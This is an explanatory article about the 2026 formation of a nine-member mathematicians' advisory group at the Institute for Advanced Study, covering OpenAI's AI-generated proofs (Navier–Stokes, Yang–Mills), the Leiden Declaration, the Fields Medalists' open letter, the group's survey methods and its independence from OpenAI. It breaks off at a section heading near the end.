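# The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study

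## The events that led to the group

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is a panel of nine mathematicians that advises AI companies on how to release mathematical results. Its members announced it in a blog post on 21 September 2026, *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On the same day OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said one of its AI models had solved more than 100 open problems. An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has answered with a proof. OpenAI wanted advice on how to publish the answers, and giving that advice became the group's first task.

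The Institute for Advanced Study, which hosts the group, is an independent research center in Princeton, New Jersey. It is not part of Princeton University and awards no degrees. Its permanent faculty and visiting scholars choose their own research, much of it in mathematics.

### How a proof becomes accepted

A mathematical result starts as a proof, an argument that derives a statement step by step from things mathematicians already know. The author writes the proof up and usually posts it online as a preprint, a paper made public before a journal's referees have reviewed it. Almost every modern mathematics paper is free to read on the preprint server arXiv, as Leila Sloman noted in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Specialists start reading at once, and if the result matters they look hard for gaps. Meanwhile the author sends the paper to a journal,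 whose editor asks one or more experts to referee it. Refereeing a long proof can take a year or more. A referee's approval means that a competent reader went through the proof and found nothing wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that the proof is right.

After a proof is published, mathematicians still want to know why the statement is true and what else the method can do. The author gives talks, people ask questions, somebody finds a shorter proof, and years later the argument may appear in a textbook. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, described this process in an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, posted by Tao (2026). They wrote that it ideally ends in a presentation that any graduate student, or even an undergraduate, can study.

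Throughout, one or more named people are responsible for the result. They get the credit, and if a referee finds a gap in the proof, they have to fill it or withdraw the claim. This only works if they understand the argument well enough to defend it, and when an AI writes the proof, there may be no one who does.

### What a Lean check adds

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI models, write mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians call this formalization. To formalize a theorem, they first write its definitions and statement as code, then write the proof as a series of steps. Each step has to follow from the definitions, earlier steps, or theorems already in Lean's library. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and rejects any step that isn't justified, even one that a human author would call obvious.

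Howlett writes in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that a Lean check "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the question mathematicians were asking. Lean's kernel checks that the proof proves the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the right one. Small mistakes in it can change the question. For instance, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean's natural numbers gives 0, because they include no negatives, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formal theorem that involves subtraction or division can therefore be easier to prove than the theorem on paper, and the kernel will accept a proof of the easier one.

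This probably matters less for a famous theorem, because many experts will read the few lines that state it, than for hundreds of lesser-known theorems released at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) looked at OpenAI's bulk release of October 2026 four days after it came out, and reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

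Referees and colleagues also ask whether the result is new, whether the paper credits the people whose ideas it uses, and whether anyone can learn something from the argument. Lean can check a proof line by line better than a referee can, but it can't settle these questions.

### The Leiden Declaration

In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of a given size in the plane. An unreleased OpenAI model found the disproof during testing, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Scientific American reported that the news shocked many mathematicians and that journal editors were already receiving more AI-written proofs than they could vet.

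In September 2025, around 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, in the Netherlands, to discuss the automation of mathematics. A working group of 16, convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union, the main global organization for mathematics, endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

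In much of the declaration, Alper and colleagues described how mathematical results are ordinarily accepted and asked people to follow the same process when they use AI. They held that human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of a paper and the completeness of its citations, whatever tools they used. Results should appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books, with press releases and blog posts in a supporting role at most. They were especially critical of announcements made "on market timelines", before other mathematicians could evaluate the work and often without a research paper. They encouraged formal proofs where feasible, but warned that errors can go unnoticed in the translation between a human concept and its encoding for a computer.

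They also explained why AI developers care about mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof without human help, so a developer can generate and check vast numbers of problems and use the results to train a model. Developers hope that the skill a model gains will carry over to reasoning in general. If that is right, they have reasons to keep producing proofs even if mathematicians don't want them.

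The declaration acknowledges an obvious weakness, which is that mathematicians have a recognized voice in universities and public policy but "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that increasingly affects their field. The working group could call on mathematicians who collaborate with industry to keep to the profession's standards, and ask professional bodies to prepare for major results that arrive by unconventional means, but it had no formal role at any company and no standing arrangement for talking to one. Portegies gave Scientific American an example of the consequences. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof model had solved three difficult competition problems, but more than a year passed before a peer-reviewed journal published the methods.

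In August OpenAI published ten more results, each on a problem whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.

### The Navier–Stokes announcement

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model it uses internally but has not released had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the rival lab Anthropic had been studying a closely related problem, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up their method after hearing of their progress. Howlett reported that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, denied that their work had any influence. Mills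 (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, quoted a more guarded company statement that OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

According to OpenAI's timetable, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumors on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, set its agents to work, and had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours, so nobody had to wait for referees to learn whether it was right. By comparison, experts needed about three years to confirm Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only earlier solution of a Millennium problem. But the three days between OpenAI's proof and its announcement left little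 time for work that Lean doesn't do, such as tracing which ideas came from whom. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach the model used, and Córdoba told Howlett that they were "a little bit in shock".

### The open letter of 11 September

Three days after the announcement, the 25 Fields Medalists published their letter. The signatories range from Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won it in 2026, and include Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Terence Tao.

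The signatories argue that mathematicians use famous hard problems to measure how well they understand a subject. In the past, a solution was a reliable sign of new insight, since nobody could reach one without it. They think AI weakens that link, because a company that treats open problems as a benchmark wants the solution and can get it without anyone gaining new understanding. They call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and conclude that the companies' goals and those of mathematicians are "severely misaligned".

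The letter also describes how the damage might happen. Companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods, or cite earlier work. The ideas in such a proof go unused until mathematicians choose to develop them, which they may not be willing to do. Students lose out too, because supervisors often pick problems to build a student's skills, and a problem that a model has already solved is a poor choice for that, though the letter doesn't spell this out. The signatories think AI could speed up real mathematical study, and that the result will depend largely on the people who control the technology.

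More than 7,000 people had signed the letter by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Tao's signature drew particular attention. He had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier, as Howlett noted in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. In the week of the letter, several mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had begun planning before the Navier–Stokes news.

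Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the medalists in Proofs and Prompts, writing that their objections "will not age well". He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and even about what counts as a proof. They came to accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and is more than any one person can fully absorb. In his view, it need not be a defect if an AI's proof takes many mathematicians to interpret.

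The example of the classification can support either side, though. Its proof took decades of work by people who understood their own parts and could teach them to others. A proof from an internal model has no such people behind it, so somebody has to volunteer to learn it well enough to teach it. In September 2026 nobody could yet say whether enough mathematicians would do so, or how many proofs they could absorb in a year. The medalists' warning about mass production was a forecast based on a few months of experience. Their complaint about haste had better support, since OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof when it was three days old.

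The letter called for urgent action from mathematicians, companies and society but didn't say what any of them should do. Tao regretted that there had been no time for the kind of consultation that preceded the Leiden Declaration. Whether mathematicians signed the letter did not predict whether they would work with the companies. Martin Hairer signed it and joined the group ten days later. Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medalist, published his reasons for not signing and also joined.

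### 21 September

The next announcement was much larger in scale. In OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, the company reported that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had now resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. OpenAI had begun training that model on 28 August, 24 days earlier. The pace had surprised the company's own mathematicians and started an internal discussion about how to inform the field. (Francesco Palma, in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), places the Navier–Stokes announcement on this day too, but OpenAI had made it on 8 September.)

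This time OpenAI sought outside advice before a bulk release, which it made on 6 October. The software developer and blogger Manton Reece (2026) guessed that the company had realized it rushed out the Navier–Stokes result, and thought the new statement sounded like "a good reset". Readers still had to take much of the statement on trust, because people outside OpenAI could not run the model. The group's own announcement therefore referred to significant results that OpenAI "report have been produced by their internal model".

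A hundred results at once strain the usual process by which mathematicians accept a result. Each result needs readers who know its area of mathematics, a search for earlier work, and someone to answer questions. If it has a Lean proof, someone must also check that the formal statement is the right one. Experts will put aside other work for a Millennium problem, but they are less likely to do so for a hundred problems in the same week, most of which matter mainly to specialists.

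OpenAI had first approached some of the future members about an advisory board of its own, but they set up an independent group instead. One of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, told The Harvard Crimson that the material AI systems produce often includes plagiarism, presents ideas unclearly and leaves parts of the scientific process undocumented, and that in most cases there is "no human who is willing to take responsibility" for it. She also thought that some of it could advance mathematics, and that the field had no established norms for handling it. On the day of the announcement, the group opened an online form to ask other mathematicians how OpenAI should release the results, and eight days later it published its first recommendations.

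## The nine members and whom they represent

The nine members hold posts in five countries, and most work in pure mathematics. The posts in the table come from AGMAI's website.

| Member | Posts | Field | Known for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| François Charles | École normale supérieure (ENS-PSL), Paris | Algebraic geometry, the study of shapes that polynomial equations define | Work on the Tate conjecture for K3 surfaces |
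| Camillo De Lellis | Institute for Advanced Study; Gran Sasso Science Institute, Italy | Analysis, including the equations of fluid flow | Bôcher Memorial Prize, 2020 |
| Timothy Gowers | Collège de France, Paris; Cambridge | Combinatorics and functional analysis | Fields Medal, 1998 |
| Martin Hairer | EPFL, Lausanne; Imperial College London | Differential equations with random noise | Fields Medal, 2014 |
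| Nikhil Srivastava | Berkeley; Simons Institute | Linear algebra and theoretical computer science | Solving the Kadison–Singer problem in 2013, with Adam Marcus and Daniel Spielman |
| Ulrike Tillmann | Oxford; Isaac Newton Institute, Cambridge | Topology | Vice president of the International Mathematical Union |
| Ravi Vakil | Stanford | Algebraic geometry | President of the American Mathematical Society |
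| Edward Witten | Institute for Advanced Study | Mathematical physics | Fields Medal, 1990, the first for a physicist |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | Harvard | Number theory | Alan T. Waterman Award, 2021 |

De Lellis's field is the closest to the Navier–Stokes dispute. He works on the equations of fluid flow and has written papers with Tristan Buckmaster, a party to the dispute. Hairer also works on differential equations, but his include a random term. *timothy gowers on field medal winners* (gaddeswarup, 2014) copies a blog post in which Gowers explains why such equations are difficult. The random term is so irregular that the equations require multiplying two distributions (generalized functions), and nobody can define such a product in general.

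### What the members have said about AI

Gowers has had more to do with AI than most pure mathematicians. His group in Cambridge tries to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how people prove them. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) conceded that language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, which removes one of the main motivations for its work. He thinks the intellectual exercise is still worthwhile, and joked that the experience gave him more reason to be against AI than for it.

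In the same post he disclosed his dealings with OpenAI. He has contacts in its mathematics group, gets early access to some of its models, typically a few days before release, and can use the Pro models for free after release. OpenAI has never paid him. He published the post four days before the Advisory Group announced itself.

Gowers didn't sign the open letter because he doesn't fully share its view that solving problems is only a means to understanding. He thinks mathematicians range from those who want to understand things so that they can solve problems to those who solve problems so that they can understand things. He didn't want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues, or himself, that they have the wrong temperament. But he agreed that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from working on problems they fail to solve. He gave the example of his own failed attempt at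 Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11, from which he learned a good deal about sequences of differences.

In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) complained that AI companies had released high-profile results on websites they control, with "abject levels of scholarship" and minimal effort at presentation. Wood made similar complaints to The Harvard Crimson, but thought it was too early to say what the new norms should be. She declined to discuss guardrails for the AI industry, saying she was "not expert enough" on AI systems in general. Futurism reported that Tillmann had joined the debate before the summer, with a statement that accompanied the Leiden Declaration.

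Press accounts differ on which members signed the open letter. Hairer is among the 25 original signatories whose names Tao posted, and he writes "we" when he describes the letter's conclusion. Dmytro Sizov (2026) must therefore be wrong to report, in *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики* on the Ukrainian news site Internetua, that De Lellis was the only member who signed. Neither De Lellis nor Witten is among the 25, though De Lellis may well have added his name later, as thousands of others did.

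### How the group got its members

According to Hairer, OpenAI proposed its own advisory board in response to the open letter. The members it approached formed the independent group with OpenAI's agreement and invited the others. Neither Hairer nor the group has said which members OpenAI approached.

OpenAI picked the first few members, who picked the rest, presumably from people they knew and trusted. This method is quick but tends to produce a group of similar people. Sizov reported that the members now control who belongs to the group. This stops OpenAI from adding a friendly member or removing a critical one, but it also gives other mathematicians no say.

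### Three meanings of "represent"

A person can represent a community in at least three ways, which the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished in the 1960s. The community may have chosen the person, as voters choose a member of parliament, and can usually remove them too. The person may resemble the community, as a good polling sample resembles the electorate. Or the person may act in the community's interest without being chosen by it or resembling it, as a guardian does for a child.

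In its announcement, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence pledged to work "for the best interest of mathematics and the mathematical community" and called itself "one possible channel of communication" with the industry. Hairer describes representing the community's interests as the group's overarching aim, but allows that it "may end up doing a terrible job at it". He also writes that mathematicians hold a very broad range of views and that the nine members "clearly don't form a representative sample".

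Mathematicians did not choose the members either. Vakil and Tillmann come closest, since each won an election to lead a large mathematical organization, but those elections were for other jobs. The group lists both by their academic posts and omits their elected offices, which suggests that they are serving as individuals. The Leiden Declaration also had no electoral mandate, but people who agreed with it could sign it. Mathematicians had no such way to endorse or reject the group.

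OpenAI described the group more broadly. Its statement, which Sizov quotes in Ukrainian, calls the group a bridge to the mathematical community and the wider public that lets mathematicians have their say on how OpenAI proceeds. Only the nine members had a direct say, and everyone else had to go through them, although the statement could suggest that mathematicians as a whole had been given a voice.

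It is easy to claim to represent a community by acting in its interest, but the claim is hard to check, especially when the community disagrees about what its interest is. The Association for Human Mathematics, for example, asks its members not to provide commercial AI companies with technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity. AHM's *Members* page gives a total of 808 people, 532 of whom also commit to not using AI models in their research. Anyone who has made the first commitment could hardly join a group whose purpose is to advise AI companies. However carefully the group picks its members, it therefore can't include mathematicians who think the profession should keep its distance from the companies. They could still send in their views, unless they regard that as consultation too.

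### Who is missing

Five of the nine members work at least partly in the United States and five at least partly in western Europe, with De Lellis in both. None lists a post in Asia, Africa, Latin America or Australia. Two are women.

The gap in career stage probably matters more. All nine members are established professors, and none is a doctoral student, postdoc or lecturer on a short contract. In October theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, recommended a new questionnaire especially to mathematicians who don't feel they have much of a voice in the discussion about AI, explicitly including graduate students. That is only one person's impression, but younger mathematicians clearly have different things at stake. On 21 September, for example, OpenAI didn't say which problems it had solved. A student three years into a thesis on an open problem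 had good reason to want the list that day, while a professor with a permanent job could more easily wait a few months for a well-written paper. Both wishes are reasonable, but someone who hasn't been in the student's position recently may underrate the student's.

The members cover a fair range of pure mathematics, plus some physics and theoretical computer science. Nobody works mainly in statistics, numerical analysis or logic, and nobody is known chiefly for formalizing proofs, although formalization was bound to come up in any advice about AI-written mathematics. The group also has no historians or philosophers, unlike the Leiden meeting. No panel of nine could cover every subject in which OpenAI reported results, but these gaps are easier to fill than the one in career stage, because members can ask a statistician, for example, what a good statistics paper looks like. Hairer writes that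 they are free to seek advice from anyone, within the limits of confidentiality.

A small group of eminent people also has advantages. A company can ignore the group's advice, but ignoring three Fields Medalists and the president of the American Mathematical Society is more embarrassing than ignoring nine mathematicians picked at random. A more representative panel would also have taken longer to assemble, and OpenAI already had its results. But the members earned their standing through their own mathematics, and that doesn't show what a postdoc in Nairobi or São Paulo would want them to say.

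### The survey

The group learned what other mathematicians wanted mainly through its online form. In the eight days before the recommendations came out, mathematicians had to hear about the form and fill it in, and the group had to read the replies and agree on a text.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes a survey that asked what it would mean for AI labs to release mathematical results responsibly. The survey, which received more than 600 replies, asked this about a specific situation in which OpenAI had announced that many results existed but had given no details. The group described its recommendations as informed by these replies and "supported by a clear plurality of respondents", and addressed them to any AI lab whose models are likely to have a significant impact on mathematics. It therefore applied answers about one company's backlog to all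 such labs. That seems safe for matters like citing earlier work, but less so for timing, because the right timing may depend on how many results a lab is holding back.

A plurality is the largest share, which can be well under half. If 600 people choose among four options and the votes split 240, 130, 120 and 110, the first option has a clear plurality with only 40% of the votes. The passage that reports the survey gives no percentages, so readers can't tell whether support was closer to 40% or 90%.

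It is also unclear whether the phrase refers to each recommendation or to the whole set, and support for the two can differ. If there were three recommendations, A, B and C, 200 people might support only A and B, another 200 only A and C, and another 200 only B and C. Each recommendation would then have the support of 400 of the 600 people, but nobody would support all three.

The respondents also selected themselves, so the usual margin of error doesn't apply. It would have been about 4 percentage points if the group had drawn 600 mathematicians at random and all of them had answered. Suppose instead that there are 20,000 mathematicians, split evenly over some proposal, and that 4% of its supporters fill in the form but only 2% of its opponents do. The group receives 400 replies in favor and 200 against, and sees two-to-one support where opinion is evenly split. Collecting ten times as many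 replies at the same relative rates would give the same wrong answer.

Nobody outside the group can say which way the replies leaned. People who object to advising AI companies at all may not have replied, while the angriest people may have been the quickest to write. The number of replies is small compared with the nearly 8,000 endorsements that Hairer reported for the open letter by 22 September, but signing a letter takes much less effort than answering a survey.

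A self-selected survey works well for finding arguments. One reply that points out a flaw in a draft rule is useful even if no one else noticed it, and 600 replies must have contained a lot that the nine members wouldn't have thought of. The survey is good evidence that the group heard a range of views before it wrote its advice, but weak evidence that mathematicians in general support that advice.

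Outsiders can't improve on this assessment, because the replies remain private. The group promised at the start not to publish any reply without its author's approval. The promise is reasonable, because a junior mathematician may not want to criticize senior colleagues or a possible employer in public. But the group could keep it and still publish totals for each question, broken down by career stage and country, which would show whether students and professors wanted the same things.

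Two later surveys handled these problems differently. Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol wrote the one that theHigherGeometer recommended, *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen 2026). He offered a short version with 6 questions and a long one with 14, and made all the replies public. Some questions cover the respondent's place in the research community and in the economy, so that readers can see how people's circumstances affect their views. Hagen intended the questionnaire as a structured discussion and says it isn't a rigorous survey.

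The other, which theHigherGeometer described in November, is a poll open only to people who have published an article in a mathematics journal in the last five years. They prove this by signing in with ORCID, a system of identifiers for researchers, or by asking a moderator. They then get an anonymous link and rate statements about AI in mathematics from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". After answering, they can see how everyone else voted, once at least five people have. They can also post their own statements for others to rate. The requirement keeps out people who aren't mathematicians, but theHigherGeometer points out that it also excludes someone who has just finished a doctorate and whose first paper is still with a journal.

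Both surveys are more open than the group's, but their respondents also chose to take part, so the totals have the same weakness. Estimating what mathematicians as a whole think would require drawing names at random from a list, such as one of recently published mathematicians, and following up with people who didn't answer, which is hard to do in eight days.

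## What the group is asked to do and what it may not decide

On 21 September, OpenAI and the group gave different descriptions of the group's job. OpenAI wanted help with results it already had. The group offered to advise the whole industry, but took on less responsibility for those results.

### Two descriptions of the job

OpenAI wrote that it was working with the group "to guide the review and communication of emerging AI results". It expected the members to help assess the significance of results and coordinate their publication. The group said its purpose was to advise AI companies "on their interactions with mathematical research and with the mathematical ...", which includes how the companies present and release results.

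The two come closest on publication. The group's first task was to advise OpenAI "on how to coordinate the release" of its results. In this description, OpenAI coordinates the release and the members advise it on how to do so, whereas in OpenAI's wording the members help coordinate it. The difference affects who is accountable if a release goes badly.

The group's statement of purpose doesn't mention reviewing results or assessing their significance. "Guiding" a review could mean only what a journal editor does, which is to choose referees and tell them what to look for, usually without checking the proof. OpenAI may have meant no more than that, but someone who read only its announcement could easily conclude that nine eminent mathematicians would check the proofs.

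Both texts also mention communication. OpenAI meant telling people about its results, while the group meant a channel between mathematicians and the industry, which mathematicians can also use to complain.

Hairer expected AI labs to spin whatever the group said for publicity. By early October, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) thought OpenAI had done something like this. In a statement on OpenAI's bulk release, AHM (2026) described the group as the body from which OpenAI "has claimed to derive its legitimacy" and accused the company of ignoring the main point of the group's advice. OpenAI's loose use of the word "review" made this hostile reading easier.

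### No power to decide

The group has no decision-making power at any AI company. AGMAI said that each company remains responsible for its own decisions. If OpenAI publishes a paper that credits the wrong person, OpenAI has to answer for it, even if it consulted the group first. This arrangement protects the members, but they can't stop a release they think is a mistake. Hairer acknowledged that the labs "can choose to simply ignore" the advice.

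The group can still put pressure on OpenAI to follow its advice, because it promised to publish its recommendations and anyone can then compare them with what the company did. A board that advised OpenAI in private could not have applied this pressure, although it might have seen more of the company's unpublished work.

The members want AI labs to help pay for the work of understanding AI-written proofs. AGMAI recommended that existing nonprofit institutions, rather than the labs or the group itself, choose which efforts to support.

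### No say over the pace

OpenAI also said that the group would not advise on the pace of the company's internal progress in mathematics. That pace depends on how many problems the company gives its models, how much computing power it uses on them and whether it ever pauses. The group does advise on the speed of publication.

The exclusion is a little odd, since the pace had surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians and led the company to look for advice. It also limits how much advice about publication can help. Suppose that OpenAI's models solve 50 open problems a week and that mathematicians can absorb 10. The backlog of proofs that nobody understands then grows by 40 a week, in public if OpenAI publishes every proof at once, or inside the company if it holds each one back until somebody is ready to study it. Better write-ups might let mathematicians absorb 15 a week, but only OpenAI can change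 how many problems its models solve.

OpenAI has a plausible reason for the exclusion. The same model presumably does other work for the company, and how fast it progresses in mathematics depends on decisions about training and computing power that affect much more than mathematics. The nine mathematicians have no special expertise in those decisions. But they know what happens to a field when somebody solves its problems faster than its researchers can follow, and that seems relevant to how many problems a company should attempt.

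The group never adopted the exclusion. Its purpose covers a company's "interactions with mathematical research", which can reasonably include the choice of which problems to attempt. Eight days after the announcement, it opened its recommendations by asking labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. A lab that agreed would nearly stop its internal progress on such problems. The exclusion is therefore best understood as a limit on the advice OpenAI was asking for. The members can still raise the subject, but OpenAI has already told them not to expect much of an answer.

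The group may also speak on other matters without being invited, and its members may comment publicly on anything except confidential information. The group has already criticized one of OpenAI's decisions, in the October dispute over a proof in quantum physics.

### Checking, judging, advising and deciding

Discussions of the group often treat four jobs as one, though different people usually do them. For a paper by a human author, it is fairly clear who does each job.

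| Job | Who usually does it | What the group had published by late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking that the proof is correct | The author and referees, sometimes with Lean | No assessment of any proof |
| Judging how much the result matters | Journal editors, prize committees and, over time, other mathematicians | No ranking of results |
| Advising how to release it | Supervisors and colleagues | General recommendations in September and a request about one proof in October |
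| Deciding whether to release it | The author | Nothing, since it has no such power |

Whether a proof is correct is a separate question from whether it is important. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a gap. But Kempe's main technique was a good one, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a version of it when they proved the theorem in 1976. By contrast, a computer can correctly prove that some 40-digit number is prime, but few people would find the proof important.

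Advice about releasing results is harder to separate from judgments of their importance. Recommending that OpenAI publish its most important results first, for example, requires knowing which ones those are. The group mostly avoided this problem by writing rules that apply to every result, such as that each proof should cite earlier work. It did write that the support a lab provides should depend on the importance and complexity of what the lab releases, but it didn't offer to judge either.

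OpenAI's description covers the first three jobs, if "review" is read generously. In its published work, the group has done only the third. Its members have almost certainly formed opinions on particular OpenAI results and may have shared them with the company privately. But the group's existence is not evidence that a given OpenAI proof is right or that it matters.

### The Yang–Mills committee

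In October OpenAI gave some of the other jobs to different people. On the 26th it announced three more results: a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves focus; a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve; and a construction of several theories in quantum physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to understand the results. According to a column by Zimubang (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews, the shepherds' work included verifying and explaining the proofs, checking which earlier work the proofs cited and deciding how to make the material public.

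The experts recommended a different release strategy for each result. Yang Liang (2026), also writing for DoNews, reported that OpenAI had obtained the local smoothing proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. On the experts' advice, OpenAI published the proof the same way as its earlier bulk release. Three computer scientists led the work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped formulate the hypothesis. OpenAI published that proof too, but the physics result went to a committee.

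The main physics result concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have calculated with the theory for decades, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Proving this is the first half of a Millennium Prize Problem, and the second half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

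*Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, named the Nobel laureate David Gross as chair of the project. The other four committee members are Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Lausson (2026) reported in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique*, on the French site Numerama, that at first only these five outsiders could read the proof.

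The committee and the group have no members in common and no known formal tie. OpenAI recruited the committee's five members itself. However, Edward Witten, a member of the group, has personal ties to the committee. He and Jaffe wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, and Gross supervised his doctorate at Princeton in the 1970s.

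### The dispute over the delay

The group objected almost at once. In a statement that theHigherGeometer quoted on 27 October, it expressed "great respect" for the five scientists but argued that understanding should develop in the open, with equal access for everyone. OpenAI had said it was delaying the release until the Lean formalization was complete. Since the company now reported that the formalization was complete, the group saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further" and asked for the proof immediately.

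It addressed the request to OpenAI, but OpenAI had left the decision to the committee, which refused. Lausson (2026) reports in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* that on the same day the five announced they would not publish the 1,147 pages until they were sure the proof was right. The committee could therefore keep a result from the public, which the group can't do at any company.

A week later, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described their checks in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. Lean had already verified the steps of the proof. The committee was comparing the definitions and the formal statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the proof in ordinary language. Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee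 put the proof on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, on 10 November with a part still missing.

In the committee's fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as a test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem can be too weak to establish a claim even when the claim is true. For example, proving that 101 is odd doesn't show that it is prime, because 105 is also odd and isn't prime. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

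This established that OpenAI's model had constructed pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter particles such as quarks. The committee had not yet assessed OpenAI's further material, which includes theories that add quarks and theories that extend the Standard Model of particle physics. The committee also criticized the first submission for not properly crediting the earlier work the construction relies on. In September, the group had asked labs to search the literature for such work before publishing.

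Each side was partly right about the delay. The group was too quick to treat a finished Lean formalization as settling the scientific questions, since the hardest one, whether the theorem was the right one, was still open. That justified checking the proof, but the committee could have done so in public. OpenAI had already announced the result, so keeping the proof private didn't stop an unverified claim from spreading. It mostly stopped other experts from looking for the same weakness, and it gave five people a head start on remarkable new physics.

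Douglas and colleagues defended a short, fixed hold because it would let a proof come out together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. They compared this to the few days arXiv holds papers for moderation. The comparison is not very strong, because arXiv's moderators don't check whether proofs are correct, and the committee took two weeks to release even the first part. The committee's better argument was that it wanted a policy it could apply to anyone who brought it a major claim. But other authors who submit work to the committee can publish it at any time, so in practice the hold affected only OpenAI's material.

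In the same statement the committee gave up the power to hold proofs back. Its members wrote that a policy of delay "should not be set by the group that applies it", and that physicists should settle the policy in an open discussion, preferably under a professional society. Until then they would not delay any release. That day, a month after OpenAI's announcement, they published all the remaining material from the company. They labeled each item as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew about. This was close to what the group had asked for in October, although the committee didn't credit the group with changing its mind. The committee will keep checking the correctness and attribution of the proofs it receives, with help from experts it plans to recruit.

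## How independent the group is from OpenAI

OpenAI does not pay the group's members, cannot dismiss them and takes no part in their discussions. But it knows far more than they do about its unreleased results, and it decides how much to tell them.

| Question | Answer | OpenAI's influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who started the group? | Mathematicians whom OpenAI had approached about a board of its own | Strong at the start |
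| Who picks the members? | The members | Only through its choice of whom to approach first |
| Who pays them? | Nobody | None known |
| Who supplies staff and legal help? | The Institute for Advanced Study | None known |
| Who sets the agenda? | OpenAI supplied the first task, but the members can add others | Some |
| Who controls information about unreleased results? | OpenAI | Nearly complete |
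| Who may publish? | The group publishes its own advice | Limited to confidential material |
| What have the members signed? | Nothing that limits their public statements, apart from confidentiality | Limited to confidential material |

Most of the evidence about the group's independence comes from its members and OpenAI. They have described their arrangement publicly but have not published the agreements or correspondence behind it.

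### How the group began

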